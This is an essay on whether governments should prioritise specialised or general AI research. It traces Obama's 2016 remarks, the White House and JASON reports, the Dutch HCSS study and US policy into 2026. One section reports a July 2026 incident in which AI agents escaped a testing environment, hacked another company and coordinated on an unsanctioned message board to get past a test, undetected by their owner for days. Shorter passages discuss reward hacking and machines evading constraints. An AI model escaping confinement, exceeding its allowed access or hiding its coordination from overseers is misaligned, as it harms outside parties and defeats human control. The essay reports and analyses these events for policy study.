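# Specialised or General AI as the Near-Term Priority for Government Research

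## What specialised AI, general AI and a research priority mean

Governments that fund artificial intelligence (AI) research have to decide whether to prioritise specialised AI, which does one task or a narrow family of tasks, over general AI, which could do any intellectual task a person can. Presidents, defence advisers and think tanks have addressed the question since 2016, and much of their disagreement comes from what they mean by the terms.

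In autumn 2016, President Barack Obama distinguished specialised from general AI in a White House conversation with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. MIT News reported that Obama chose Ito for the conversation, which was part of an issue of WIRED that Obama guest-edited. Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars* reproduces the passage, in which Obama describes "specialized AI" as "using algorithms and computers to figure out increasingly complex tasks". He associates "generalized AI" with science fiction in which computers become smarter than people, decide that people are not much use, and drug them or shut them in a simulation. His science advisers had given him the impression that this was still "a reasonably long way away".

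Obama was speaking informally, and his contrast does not separate how many kinds of task a machine can do, how well it does them, and whether it forms its own purposes. The phrase "increasingly complex" also sets no limit on breadth, so a machine that mastered one hard task after another would still count as specialised under his wording even when it could do nearly every task.

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is a report to the Pentagon by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. It gives two definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technical name for general AI. The summary describes AGI as the attempt to build machines that can "successfully perform any task that a human might do". The introduction defines it as the ability to "perform any intellectual task that a human being can", a phrase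 the panel took from Wikipedia, which suggests how unsettled the term was. Only the summary's wording covers physical work such as bricklaying. Here we use the introduction's wording, which is the usual one.

The panel also associated AGI with "sustaining long-term goals and intent", and it warned that "autonomy" is ambiguous. People use the word to mean either free will or the much more prosaic ability to act on a complicated set of rules. The X-47B, an unmanned aircraft that can take off from and land on a carrier, has autonomy only in the second sense, and JASON did not count it as even a small step towards AGI.

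AGI was also the name of a research field, which JASON described as small in both number of researchers and funding. An official in 2017 could therefore decline to fund people who called their work AGI and still fund work under another heading that led in the same direction.

### Range and performance

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, used three classes rather than two in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), a study of what AI would mean for smaller armed forces. The study defines narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence "for specific tasks". General AI meets "the full range of human performance across any task". Superintelligence exceeds human intelligence across any task.

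HCSS's scheme combines two different measures, range and performance. Narrow and general AI differ chiefly in range, meaning the number and variety of tasks that a system can do with some success. General AI and superintelligence have the same range but differ in performance, meaning how well the system does each task compared with people. "Human-level" refers to performance and "general" to range, and a system can have either property without the other. The scheme has no category for narrow systems that perform poorly, which hardly matters, but it also has none for broad systems that perform unevenly, and that gap has become very important.

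Narrow AI, in HCSS's sense, has to match a person on one intellectual task or a few related ones. General AI has to match a person on every intellectual task that people do, so a single failure disqualifies it. How demanding this is depends on who the person is. A machine that had to equal the best specialist at every task would have to do more than any human being ever has, since nobody can read X-rays, draft treaties and prove theorems all to a professional standard. Equalling an ordinary adult would be a far lower bar. Neither JASON's definition nor HCSS's specifies which comparison to make, so two officials can read the same sentence and disagree by many years about when general AI will arrive, or about whether it already has.

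### Four cases

The table classifies four kinds of system by each source's wording, to show where the definitions of 2016 and 2017 work and where they fail.

| System | Obama | JASON | HCSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Specialised | Specific task | Narrow |
| Protein-structure predictor | Specialised | Specific task | Narrow, if the comparison with people makes sense |
| Language model that writes code and answers medical questions | Specialised, on a literal reading | Neither a specific task nor AGI | No class |
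| The same model, fine-tuned for one ministry | Specialised | Specific in its use but not in its abilities | Narrow in its use only |

The Go program is easy to classify as specialised, because it plays one board game better than people do and can do nothing else. JASON remarked that people had long thought the game needed "generalized human intelligence". Those people reasoned that a person who plays Go well has a general mind, so a machine that plays it well must have one too. That inference was wrong, and it deserves suspicion when a machine passes a medical examination. A test need not measure in a machine what it measures in people, who come to it with all their other abilities.

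A protein-structure predictor takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the shape into which the chain folds. Its range is narrow, so it is clearly specialised. Its performance is hard to judge by the standard "equals or exceeds human intelligence", because biologists establish these shapes chiefly by laboratory measurement and nobody works them out by inspecting the sequence, which leaves little human performance to compare. A specialised system can therefore be very useful without being human-level in any meaningful sense.

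A large language model learns from a vast body of text to continue whatever text its user supplies. The same trained model writes computer code and answers questions about a patient's symptoms, though its makers did not build it specifically for either job. It is a general-purpose model, meaning one trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks. JASON distinguished AI "oriented around specific tasks" from AGI, which "seeks general cognitive abilities". A large language model is too broad to fit the first description, but its breadth does not establish that it can do *any* intellectual task a person can, so it does not qualify as AGI either. It falls outside HCSS's classes for the same reason. It counts as specialised AI on Obama's wording, because it figures out increasingly complex tasks and need not have any plans against its users, but he is very unlikely to have had such models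 in mind.

The model may turn out to be an unfinished general AI, but defining it that way would let any broad system count as general, however badly it performed. The difference between the two is still one of degree. If a general-purpose model improved on one task after another until it matched people on all of them, it would have become general AI without anyone having started a separate project to build it. The people who drew the distinction in 2016 wrote as though the two were different undertakings.

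Suppose, finally, that a finance ministry fine-tunes the language model to draft good replies to taxpayers. Engineers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case letters from taxpayers and the replies that officials approved. The result is a general-purpose model in a specialised use. Its job and its last stage of training are narrow, but its earlier training was broad, and unless someone takes steps to prevent it, the model may still write code or discuss symptoms for any clerk who asks. The ministry's accounts would nevertheless show a specialised project, and the cost of the broad training would appear in another organisation's accounts.

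### What a government may mean by priority

"Priority" is also ambiguous. A minister who promises to make general AI a research priority may mean any of four policies, which differ in cost, risk and who does the work.

The minister may mean paying researchers to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. This is what JASON meant by the field of AGI, and it is how most people understand the minister's phrase.

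Applying AI, by contrast, means using systems that already exist. In practice these are general-purpose models and specialised systems, because general AI can't be applied until someone has made it. A large example is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented it as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, in which the Department of Energy would combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data in a single platform for experiments. The spending is meant to improve science, however specialised or general the AI turns out to be.

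A government may also fund research on making general AI safe. Part of this is ordinary engineering to achieve qualities that any ministry wants in any system, such as reliability, accountability and verifiability, which JASON called the "ilities". General AI raises a harder problem, which a Go program does not, if it can sustain goals of its own. Its operators then have to know what those goals are and be able to correct them.

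The cheapest policy towards general AI is to watch for its arrival by testing the systems that companies produce, recording what they can do, and telling ministers when the results change. The US Department of Commerce has a body for this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted that the renamed centre would continue to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of AI much as before. Watching can also serve as a policy towards specialised AI. HCSS advised smaller armed forces to monitor the leaders in narrow military AI and buy when it suited them.

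A government can refuse to build general AI and still fund the other three. Some American legislators would go further and forbid anyone to build the most powerful kind. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes two bills from September 2026, one from Senator Bernie Sanders and one from Representative Greg Casar, neither of which has become law. They would prohibit "artificial superintelligence" and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee advanced systems and enforce safety requirements. The department would need to monitor what systems can do and research which requirements work. The House bill would also delay some work on applying AI. Until the department had its staff and rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model whose training had taken at least 10²⁵ computing operations. This would include the finance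 ministry's engineers if their model were that large.

The four policies overlap. An evaluator who devises a hard test gives developers a target, and a technique that makes a model more dependable also makes it easier to sell. But each policy funds different work, and an argument against one usually doesn't apply to all of them.

Research also has to be distinguished from application. The Pentagon's budget code for basic research (research without a set application) is 6.1, and JASON confined its study to unclassified work at that level. A 6.1 grant to find out why neural networks fail may serve specialised and general AI equally. A contract to adapt a language model for a supply depot is application, even if the model is general. Identifying a government's priority therefore requires checking what its money buys, which a programme's name does not always show.

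### The official label "Super Intelligence"

In the United States, the name is now even less helpful. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Its stated reason, in the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's leading systems do far more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The newspaper attributed the change to the public's growing dislike of AI.

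Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the president as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". In its older sense, superintelligence is AI that exceeds people at practically every intellectual task. The Sanders and Casar bills would ban something close to this, namely AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Some members of Congress proposed these bans within a week of the president instructing the civil service to call its existing software by nearly the same name.

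Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the clause that gives the new label, "Super Intelligence", the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* summarises the Navy's own instructions, which repeat that meaning: a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition doesn't mention range or performance, so it covers both the Go program and the finance ministry's letter-writer. It may not cover a machine that chose its own objectives, which is nearest to what Obama and JASON feared or hoped for under the name of general AI.

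The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of basic research, confirms the change on its official page *Super Intelligence*. NSF cites the order, says it is updating its communications to match, and states that it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s", although it was not funding machines superior to people at that time. Elsewhere it applies the term "super intelligence system" to a tool that monitors hospital patients for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which is specialised AI by any definition. NASA has also adopted the term, and its existing uses of AI include navigating Mars rovers. Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* points out that a technology can receive the new name without showing any new ability.

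The meaning of "Super Intelligence" could still change. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a federal definition, and only Congress can put a new one into statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order. Until Congress does so, a programme with "Super Intelligence" in its title may aim at general AI, at a specialised tool such as a better sepsis alarm, or at neither, so readers have to check what work it funds. On the NSF page, the "Find funding in SI" link opens a search for "artificial intelligence".

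## Obama's 2016 case for attending to specialised AI first

Obama and Ito spoke in August 2016 in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. According to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, they talked for over an hour with Scott Dadich, the editor-in-chief of WIRED, on subjects from national security to the meaning of Star Trek. WIRED put the interview online on 12 October, and the White House released two documents on AI policy the same day. Obama never set out a formal case for putting specialised AI first, so readers have to piece it together from his remarks and his officials' writings, and the two do not entirely agree.

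### The interview

ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* reproduces passages in which Obama says that specialised AI is already used in medicine, transport and electricity distribution, and that he expects it to make the economy far more productive. He also feared that it could eliminate jobs, increase inequality and hold down wages, with the worst effects on low-paid workers. In a passage printed in Futurism's *Obama: Synthetic Intelligence Will Totally Transform Our Future*, he said that most people were worried about a machine replacing them at work, rather than about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human intelligence.

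Dadich then asked about Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that AI would outpace people's ability to understand it. Obama replied that he thought specialised AI posed a more immediate concern, and a solvable one. He reasoned that if a computer can play Go, an algorithm that maximises profits on the New York Stock Exchange is probably within sight, and whoever had it first could bring down the market or at least raise doubts about its integrity. He then imagined an algorithm ordered to penetrate the nuclear codes and work out how to launch some missiles. If that was its only job, and it taught itself and was very effective, he said, "then you've got problems". The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom then directed, reprinted the exchange.

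The trading program is specialised by any definition, but the program that tries to obtain nuclear codes is harder to classify. It has a single goal, yet breaking into well-guarded systems takes many different skills, and a machine with all of them would have a much wider range than a Go program. Obama counted it as specialised because it had only one job, which classifies it by purpose rather than ability. An able machine that pursues one goal regardless of everything else is close to what Bostrom was worried about, so the immediate and distant concerns already overlapped.

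Obama summarised his directive to his national security team as "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted the team to worry about hostile states and other groups that might penetrate computer systems. He thought defending against them was not conceptually different from existing cybersecurity work, though the government would have to do it better because its attackers would be better too. Treating the directive as a research priority is partly an interpretation, because Obama was ranking threats for security officials rather than telling research agencies what to fund. The words "as much" and "yet" also leave room for some worry about machines, and for more of it later.

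Obama did not distinguish between specialised and general AI when he discussed research funding. He wanted the government to regulate with a "relatively light touch" while technologies were new and to invest heavily in basic and applied research. He said the space programme had once taken half a percent of national output, which he equated to $80 billion a year in 2016. He thought the government was spending "probably less than a billion" on AI. The official figure for unclassified AI research in 2015 was about $1.1 billion. Obama expected spending to accelerate but did not promise to match the space programme.

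Obama wanted public money in AI because he thought the technology would otherwise fail to represent the values of a diverse community. MIT News reported that he also complained that society's commitment to basic research had diminished, and Ito pointed out that most of the billion-dollar laboratories were by then in the private sector. These arguments don't favour specialised AI over general AI. If public funding brings a community's values into a technology, the case for funding general AI is at least as strong as the case for funding a program that reads X-rays.

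### The two White House documents

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sets out the administration's considered view. The Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, described a "broad chasm" between the narrow systems of the time and general AI. Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems but had made little progress, because each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods. The Council agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

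*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was that general AI was still far off. Another was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The report said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to attack existing security, privacy and safety risks while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

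The Council made some provision for general AI. It had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some expected single systems to take on broader and less structured tasks, until a robot could do all the routine cleaning of a house as well as a person. Others would look for one method that did the work of several. The rest would look for solutions to particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a model that had learnt to translate English into Spanish could use that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian. The Council recommended that a federal subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch for them in other countries, and that industry keep the government informed of its progress.

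The companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, comes from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates unclassified computing research. The plan's first strategy, to make long-term investments in AI research, has a heading on "general-purpose artificial intelligence", by which NITRD meant general AI rather than a general-purpose model in the present sense. Most researchers thought general AI was decades away and would require "a long-term, sustained research effort". The Council had argued that general AI should have little effect on policy because it was so far off. NITRD's plan treats the same distance as a reason for patient funding, and points out that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, went back to work in the 1960s and took more than thirty years to succeed.

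The plan also calls for research on the safety of software that might one day rewrite itself. Researchers would look for ways to check that such a system still behaves as its designers intended, infer what its users want, and confine it while people evaluate it.

The administration held that general AI should not be the main driver of policy, but it recommended research towards general AI, research on making it safe, and monitoring for its arrival. It is unclear how much money this work was to receive, because the plan set no agency's budget and did not list its strategies in order of priority. NITRD's test for federal support was whether industry was unlikely to do the work. General AI, which offered no near-term profit in 2016, could meet that test as easily as a specialised system for public health.

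### The argument in four premises

Taken together, the interview and the documents yield an argument for attending to specialised AI first:

1. General AI is far off.
2. Specialised AI brings benefits and dangers now.
3. Work on the problems of present systems also prepares for the problems of later ones.
4. If general AI does approach, there will be time to see it coming and react.

Most experts agreed that general AI was a long way off. In their covering letter to the Council's report, Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer said it was very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. But distance alone does not justify leaving general AI until later, because preparing for it may also take a long time, and it could arrive without warning even if it is thirty years away.

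The benefits of specialised AI are easier to establish. NITRD described a competition in 2016 to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The best AI system had an error rate of 7.5 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for a pathologist reviewing the same images. Combining their judgements reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, so the system was very useful even though it was less accurate than the pathologist. This is a good reason to pay attention to specialised AI, but a weaker reason to spend public money on it, since the Council expected the private sector to be the main engine of progress.

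The most important part of this case is the idea that present work prepares for later problems, because if the right policies are the same either way, it hardly matters when general AI arrives. The White House had asked the public for comments on AI in June 2016, and several of the 161 responses bear on this point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep highly capable AI under control, collected extracts from them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Stephen Smith, writing for an association of AI researchers, supported the Council's view. He held that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so engineers could borrow the safety practices of other fields.

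Some of the problems that Bostrom's institute proposed for funding also appear in very simple machines. One is reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal through a shortcut that its designers did not want. For example, a cleaning robot might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. Learning to prevent this in a cleaning robot would presumably help researchers prevent it in a much more capable system.

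Andrew Critch of MIRI gave a reason to doubt that such lessons would carry over. Machine-learning researchers had made progress by building something and seeing what happened, which is often quicker than working out the result in advance. They could not safely treat a superintelligent machine that way, because it might find unforeseen ways round their constraints. They would need the habits of computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break their own systems. If Critch was right, researchers could even learn the wrong habits from success with present systems. The Council's "almost exactly the same" was too strong in any case, since NITRD had called in its plan for research on self-rewriting software, a problem no Go program posed.

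### The replies of 2016

MIRI called the Council's report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI "reasonable". In MIRI's own submission, Nate Soares had advised against broad regulation and asked for technical research on safety and control, which is roughly what the administration proposed. MIRI's approval suggests that in 2016 a person could take the long-term danger very seriously and still accept most of the Council's near-term policy, provided that research on long-term safety went ahead.

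Bill Hibbard, who had argued in a 2002 book for democratic control of AI, was much less satisfied. The Council had noted that many people compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) compared it instead with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that minds have a physical basis, so technology will inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. He gave no date, so his argument does not contradict the claim that general AI was far off. He also suspected, but did not show, that the White House had played down AI's impact to avoid alarming people.

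Hibbard's practical complaint, which has held up better, was that the Council made weak recommendations on transparency because it underestimated AI. He thought the public should have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced system, and that the government should work to detect and analyse powerful AI as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Council wanted industry to keep the government updated, but Hibbard wanted the government to find out for itself. He cited Volkswagen's emissions scandal as evidence that respectable companies may hide wrongdoing in secret software.

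Alan Bundy, an AI specialist at the University of Edinburgh, took the opposite view of the Council's priorities. In his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), he wrote that the report "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity". He called the successful programs of the day idiot savants and saw no sign that progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. The Council did not entirely ignore those concerns, given the list of milestones and the three recommendations on monitoring. Among Bundy's criticisms was that the Council had not brought out how much faster AI disrupts societies than they can readjust. He was thinking of unemployment caused by narrow systems, but the criticism counts against his own confidence, because a society that adjusts too slowly to those systems can hardly count on adjusting in time to general AI.

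### Whether there would be time to react

Obama thought there was time to prepare for general intelligence, though he saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would indicate it was on the horizon. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, he said that if it came over three or five decades, "if ever", he expected the next generations "to see it coming and figure it out".

Ito generally agreed, but said a few people believed there was a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, or by 2026. He thought it would need "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", and that one could monitor when these were likely to happen. Obama joked in reply that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord" to pull it out of the wall when they saw general AI about to emerge. As the joke suggests, the argument works only if there are signs, somebody recognises them in time, and that person can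 stop the machine.

The signs of approaching general AI have been less helpful than Ito hoped. On a plain reading, large language models have passed two of the Council's tests. One method now handles translation, programming and medical questions, where engineers once needed several, and a model that has learnt from general text can write Russian poetry without separate training. An official using the Council's list would have noticed this and still not known how near general AI was. The Council also had not said what the government should do when AI reached a milestone. It did foresee that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor.

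An incident in July 2026 showed that a company may also fail to notice what its own AI systems are doing. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board in an attempt to get past a hacking test.

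Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day, unaware of its own part in it. OpenAI was also investigating a breach, and did not realise that the two were the same incident until it asked for help on 20 July, twelve days after the main attack began.

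The incident does not refute Obama, because it was not the arrival of general AI and he had decades in mind rather than days. But it does count against the idea of having somebody close to the power cord. Nobody was closer than OpenAI, which owned the agents and could have switched them off, but it did not know there was anything to switch off. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* recounts from the Wall Street Journal that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with the help of an openly available Chinese model. Hugging Face reacted fairly fast, but it did so as the victim, defending its own systems against an attacker it could not identify. A government subcommittee that relied on industry for its information would have been further from the cord than either company.

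OpenAI has since begun to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions more closely, according to Fortune. The best argument that there will still be time to react is that better monitoring may well shorten the delay next time. But that depends on work done in advance, and Obama had been content to leave much of that work to later generations.

The incident also fits neither half of Obama's directive to the security team. Machines were not taking over the world, and no hostile group was using them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The incident is closer to Obama's example of a very effective algorithm with a single job. NITRD had listed the confinement of systems under evaluation as research for long-term safety, alongside machines that rewrite themselves. Ten years later, OpenAI failed to confine agents in an ordinary test.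 Research on a problem classed as long-term might have helped with a present one, which reverses the order of preparation that the Council recommended.

### Obama's later statements

By September 2026 Obama was much less relaxed. The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it's too late* (2026) describes his remarks at a private fundraiser, which the New York Times had reported from a partial transcript supplied by his office. He told the donors that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". He urged Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to put together a framework for a public conversation on AI if the party won the House in November. Singharia adds in *Can be dangerous* that Obama wanted candidates for the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination to present a strategy for AI's safety risks and economic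 effects.

He was more specific in remarks that appear in Business Today's *Market forces can't guarantee AI safety*. He argued that companies were releasing autonomous agents because they had to sell a product and justify their valuations. Less autonomous tools, he said, could do the scientific work needed for better cancer treatments and cleaner energy. He still holds part of his 2016 position, since he wants the benefits of AI without the most worrying kind of machine. But he now distinguishes systems by how much they do without supervision, and a general-purpose model could fall into either group.

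Obama has also changed his mind about who or what might cause harm. He still mentioned malicious people and lost jobs, but he added that an agent with poor instructions could pursue its objective in ways its controllers never intended. He worried about the psychological effect of AI companions on children, a danger similar to one Hibbard raised in 2016 when he wrote about children who learn to talk by talking with machines.

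Obama has also dropped his earlier preference for light regulation. "Government has to be regulating this," he said, comparing AI with aviation, medicines and food, which the federal government has long regulated. He rejected an argument he attributed to David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, that market forces and lawsuits after the event would make companies careful enough. He thought state laws could not deal with software that operates across borders, and that companies' voluntary restraint was only a stopgap until the federal government acted.

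## Why defence advisers and officials doubted human-level AI

In January 2017, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended that the Pentagon spend little on general AI. Defence officials and their advisers doubted that anyone would build it soon, that the armed forces needed it, and that commanders could trust it. These doubts are separate, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

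### The JASON study

The JASON scientists are independent of the Pentagon and historically secretive, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation administers their reports. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists described the reports as purely advisory but highly valued and often influential. The Pentagon told Motherboard that it considers all the reports when deciding what research to fund.

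The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsored the JASON study. The panel heard 17 speakers over three days in June and July 2016. Nine came from universities, seven from government and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company. All the briefings were unclassified, and nobody briefed the panel on the Pentagon's own development programmes. The panel was therefore poorly placed to notice secret work or a change that began inside companies.

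The officials who commissioned the study were keener on general AI than the panel was. In their statement of work, they observed that self-driving cars, robot vacuum cleaners and space probes did reasonably well in narrow, structured settings but coped badly with the open, uncertain environments that matter most to armed forces. To build machines that could cope, the officials wrote, "we must develop the science base" for general AI. They then put four questions to the panel.

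| The Pentagon's question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs that a machine needs to acquire knowledge generally? | "Generally speaking, no." Progress is broad in its uses but still "domain specific". |
| Can they create elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in large, uncertain, open domains? | Deep learning works in some open domains, notably city driving, but not because anyone has created elements of general intelligence. |
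| Do scientists understand social thinking well enough to build machines that users trust, and that represent users' goals and plans? | No on trust. There is considerable potential for representing goals and plans. |
| Can people trust such machines, and verify that they do what people want? | Methods of verification are immature, and the Pentagon could help to improve them. |

The second answer challenged the officials' assumption that a machine needs general intelligence to cope with an open environment. JASON pointed to cars that drove in city traffic without it. If enough specialised training can prepare a machine for an open environment, the armed forces can have robust machines without general AI.

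However, JASON was inconsistent about how well the cars drove. The panel said in its summary that policy now limited self-driving vehicles more than technology did. But in its chapter on military uses, it said that their performance was only just becoming acceptable in benign surroundings, and that the Pentagon would need at least a decade of challenging work to follow the same path. This second assessment supports the officials' complaint about narrow machines.

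### Whether general AI was near

JASON's doubt about timing was based on its view of deep learning, which uses neural networks made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers train the network on examples, comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. With enough layers, examples and computing power, networks had exceeded typical human performance in recognising faces and speech.

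JASON argued that each of these successes had stayed within its own domain. In 1997 the New York Times had written that if a computer beat a human Go champion, it would show that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo beat one in 2016, using neural networks, a massive search through possible moves and trial-and-error learning. The panel saw no breakthrough in general machine thinking in that win, or in the fast search that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. It expected deep learning to affect general AI "only modestly" and found no sign of a revolution in general AI to match the one in specialised AI.

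The forecast was wrong about deep learning, and the report describes an early form of the technique that proved it wrong. In a few lines on networks with memory, JASON explained that engineers can train a network on language by feeding it a sentence one word at a time, with the next word as the correct answer. The panel noted that such a network could help translate the sentence or answer questions about it. Large language models use a different network design, but their basic training is still to predict what comes next. JASON treated this technique as one of several tools for handling speech and text, and did not consider what might happen if somebody applied it to a very large share of everything people have written.

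The JASON panel was more cautious in its discussion of pictures. It described a street scene in which a person plays an accordion beside a bag for tips, and said no machine of the time could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the bag. But it saw "no clear, bright line" between what computer vision could already do and what seemed to need general intelligence. It thought deep learning might be able to discuss the question plausibly, given a large enough record of human activity. General-purpose models that accept images now discuss questions of this kind, so the panel's suggestion about deep learning was a better forecast than its conclusion.

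John Launchbury, who directed the information office of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, had briefed the panel on its first day. Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which has the same title as his briefing, sets out his argument. He divided AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote their knowledge as rules, as tax lawyers did for the program TurboTax. The second was statistical learning, which includes deep learning. He thought these systems perceived and learned well but had little ability to reason or to transfer knowledge between domains. He hoped a third wave of systems would build models of how things work, explain their decisions, and learn from one or two examples, whereas a handwriting program needed 50,000 or more.

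Launchbury's programme closely resembles general AI, though it doesn't use the name, since perceiving, learning, abstracting and reasoning make up much of what people mean by general intelligence. DARPA could therefore be sceptical of talk about machines surpassing people and still fund research in that direction. His forecast that the first two waves would not be enough has had mixed results. Language models use second-wave methods, yet they carry knowledge between domains far better than he thought such systems could. He was unimpressed by some of the excitement about these models. Galois' *The Trajectory of AI* advertises a talk, given eight years after he first described the waves, in which he offered them as a way to understand ChatGPT and its rivals, about which people were making "many crazy claims".

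Doubt about timing persisted for several years after the JASON report. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, Ilachinski (2020) wrote that general AI was "at best, decades off" and might never come. He had good reasons to distrust enthusiasm about AI. In 1958 the New York Times had reported that a Navy device, a forerunner of today's neural networks, would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Ilachinski had also watched two academics with no military experience tell senior commanders that a poker-playing program could easily be adapted to military operations.

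Ilachinski's own account of Go should have made him less confident. He noted that when AlphaGo beat a highly ranked player, most experts had expected such a victory to take another 15 to 20 years. If experts can be that wrong about one board game, their estimates for general AI deserve wide margins in both directions. He also warned the Pentagon that deep learning might already have entered an era of diminishing returns, in which more computing power brought only marginal improvements. Six years later, OpenAI's agents, which run on deep learning, broke into another company's systems, which is more than a marginal improvement on a poker program.

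Andrew Owen Martin, the secretary of a British society for AI research, went much further than JASON. He told Motherboard that general AI was not possible, and compared the idea to digging a tunnel to the moon. JASON's claim was limited to the state of the field in 2016, so it needs regular review.

### Whether the armed forces needed it

Even an official who expected general AI within ten years could doubt that the armed forces should pay for it. In 2016 the Pentagon was pursuing a "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to gain a technological advantage over rivals, as it had done with nuclear weapons and then precision-guided ones. The plan included machines that react faster than people, software that helps commanders decide, and cooperation between manned and unmanned vehicles. JASON found that none of these elements depended on future advances in general AI.

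The weapons of the time also did not need human-level AI. One of JASON's examples was the Samsung SGR-A1, a robot sentry for the Korean demilitarised zone that can ask an approaching person for a password and shoot if the answer is wrong. The machine is alarming, but it follows rules people gave it. A more elaborate sentry would not bring anyone closer to a machine that sets its own goals, for the reason JASON gave about the X-47B aircraft.

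Robert Work, deputy defence secretary under Obama and then Trump, made the same distinction in public. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports him telling an audience in 2016 that the Pentagon wanted to improve and speed up human control of its forces, and was not trying to build Skynet, the machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films. In an October 2018 speech, after leaving office, he described Skynet and the Terminators as general-AI weapons, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Doesn’t Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says* (2018). Work (2018) said the armed forces wanted "narrow AI systems" that could work out several ways to do a set task and choose among them.

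Work's narrow system could need broad knowledge, because a machine that plans its own way of carrying out whatever task a commander sets might have to know about terrain, weather, fuel and the enemy's habits. Like Obama in his nuclear-codes example, Work classified the machine by the job people gave it, however wide its range might be. By that standard, he could have accepted a general-purpose model that obeyed orders.

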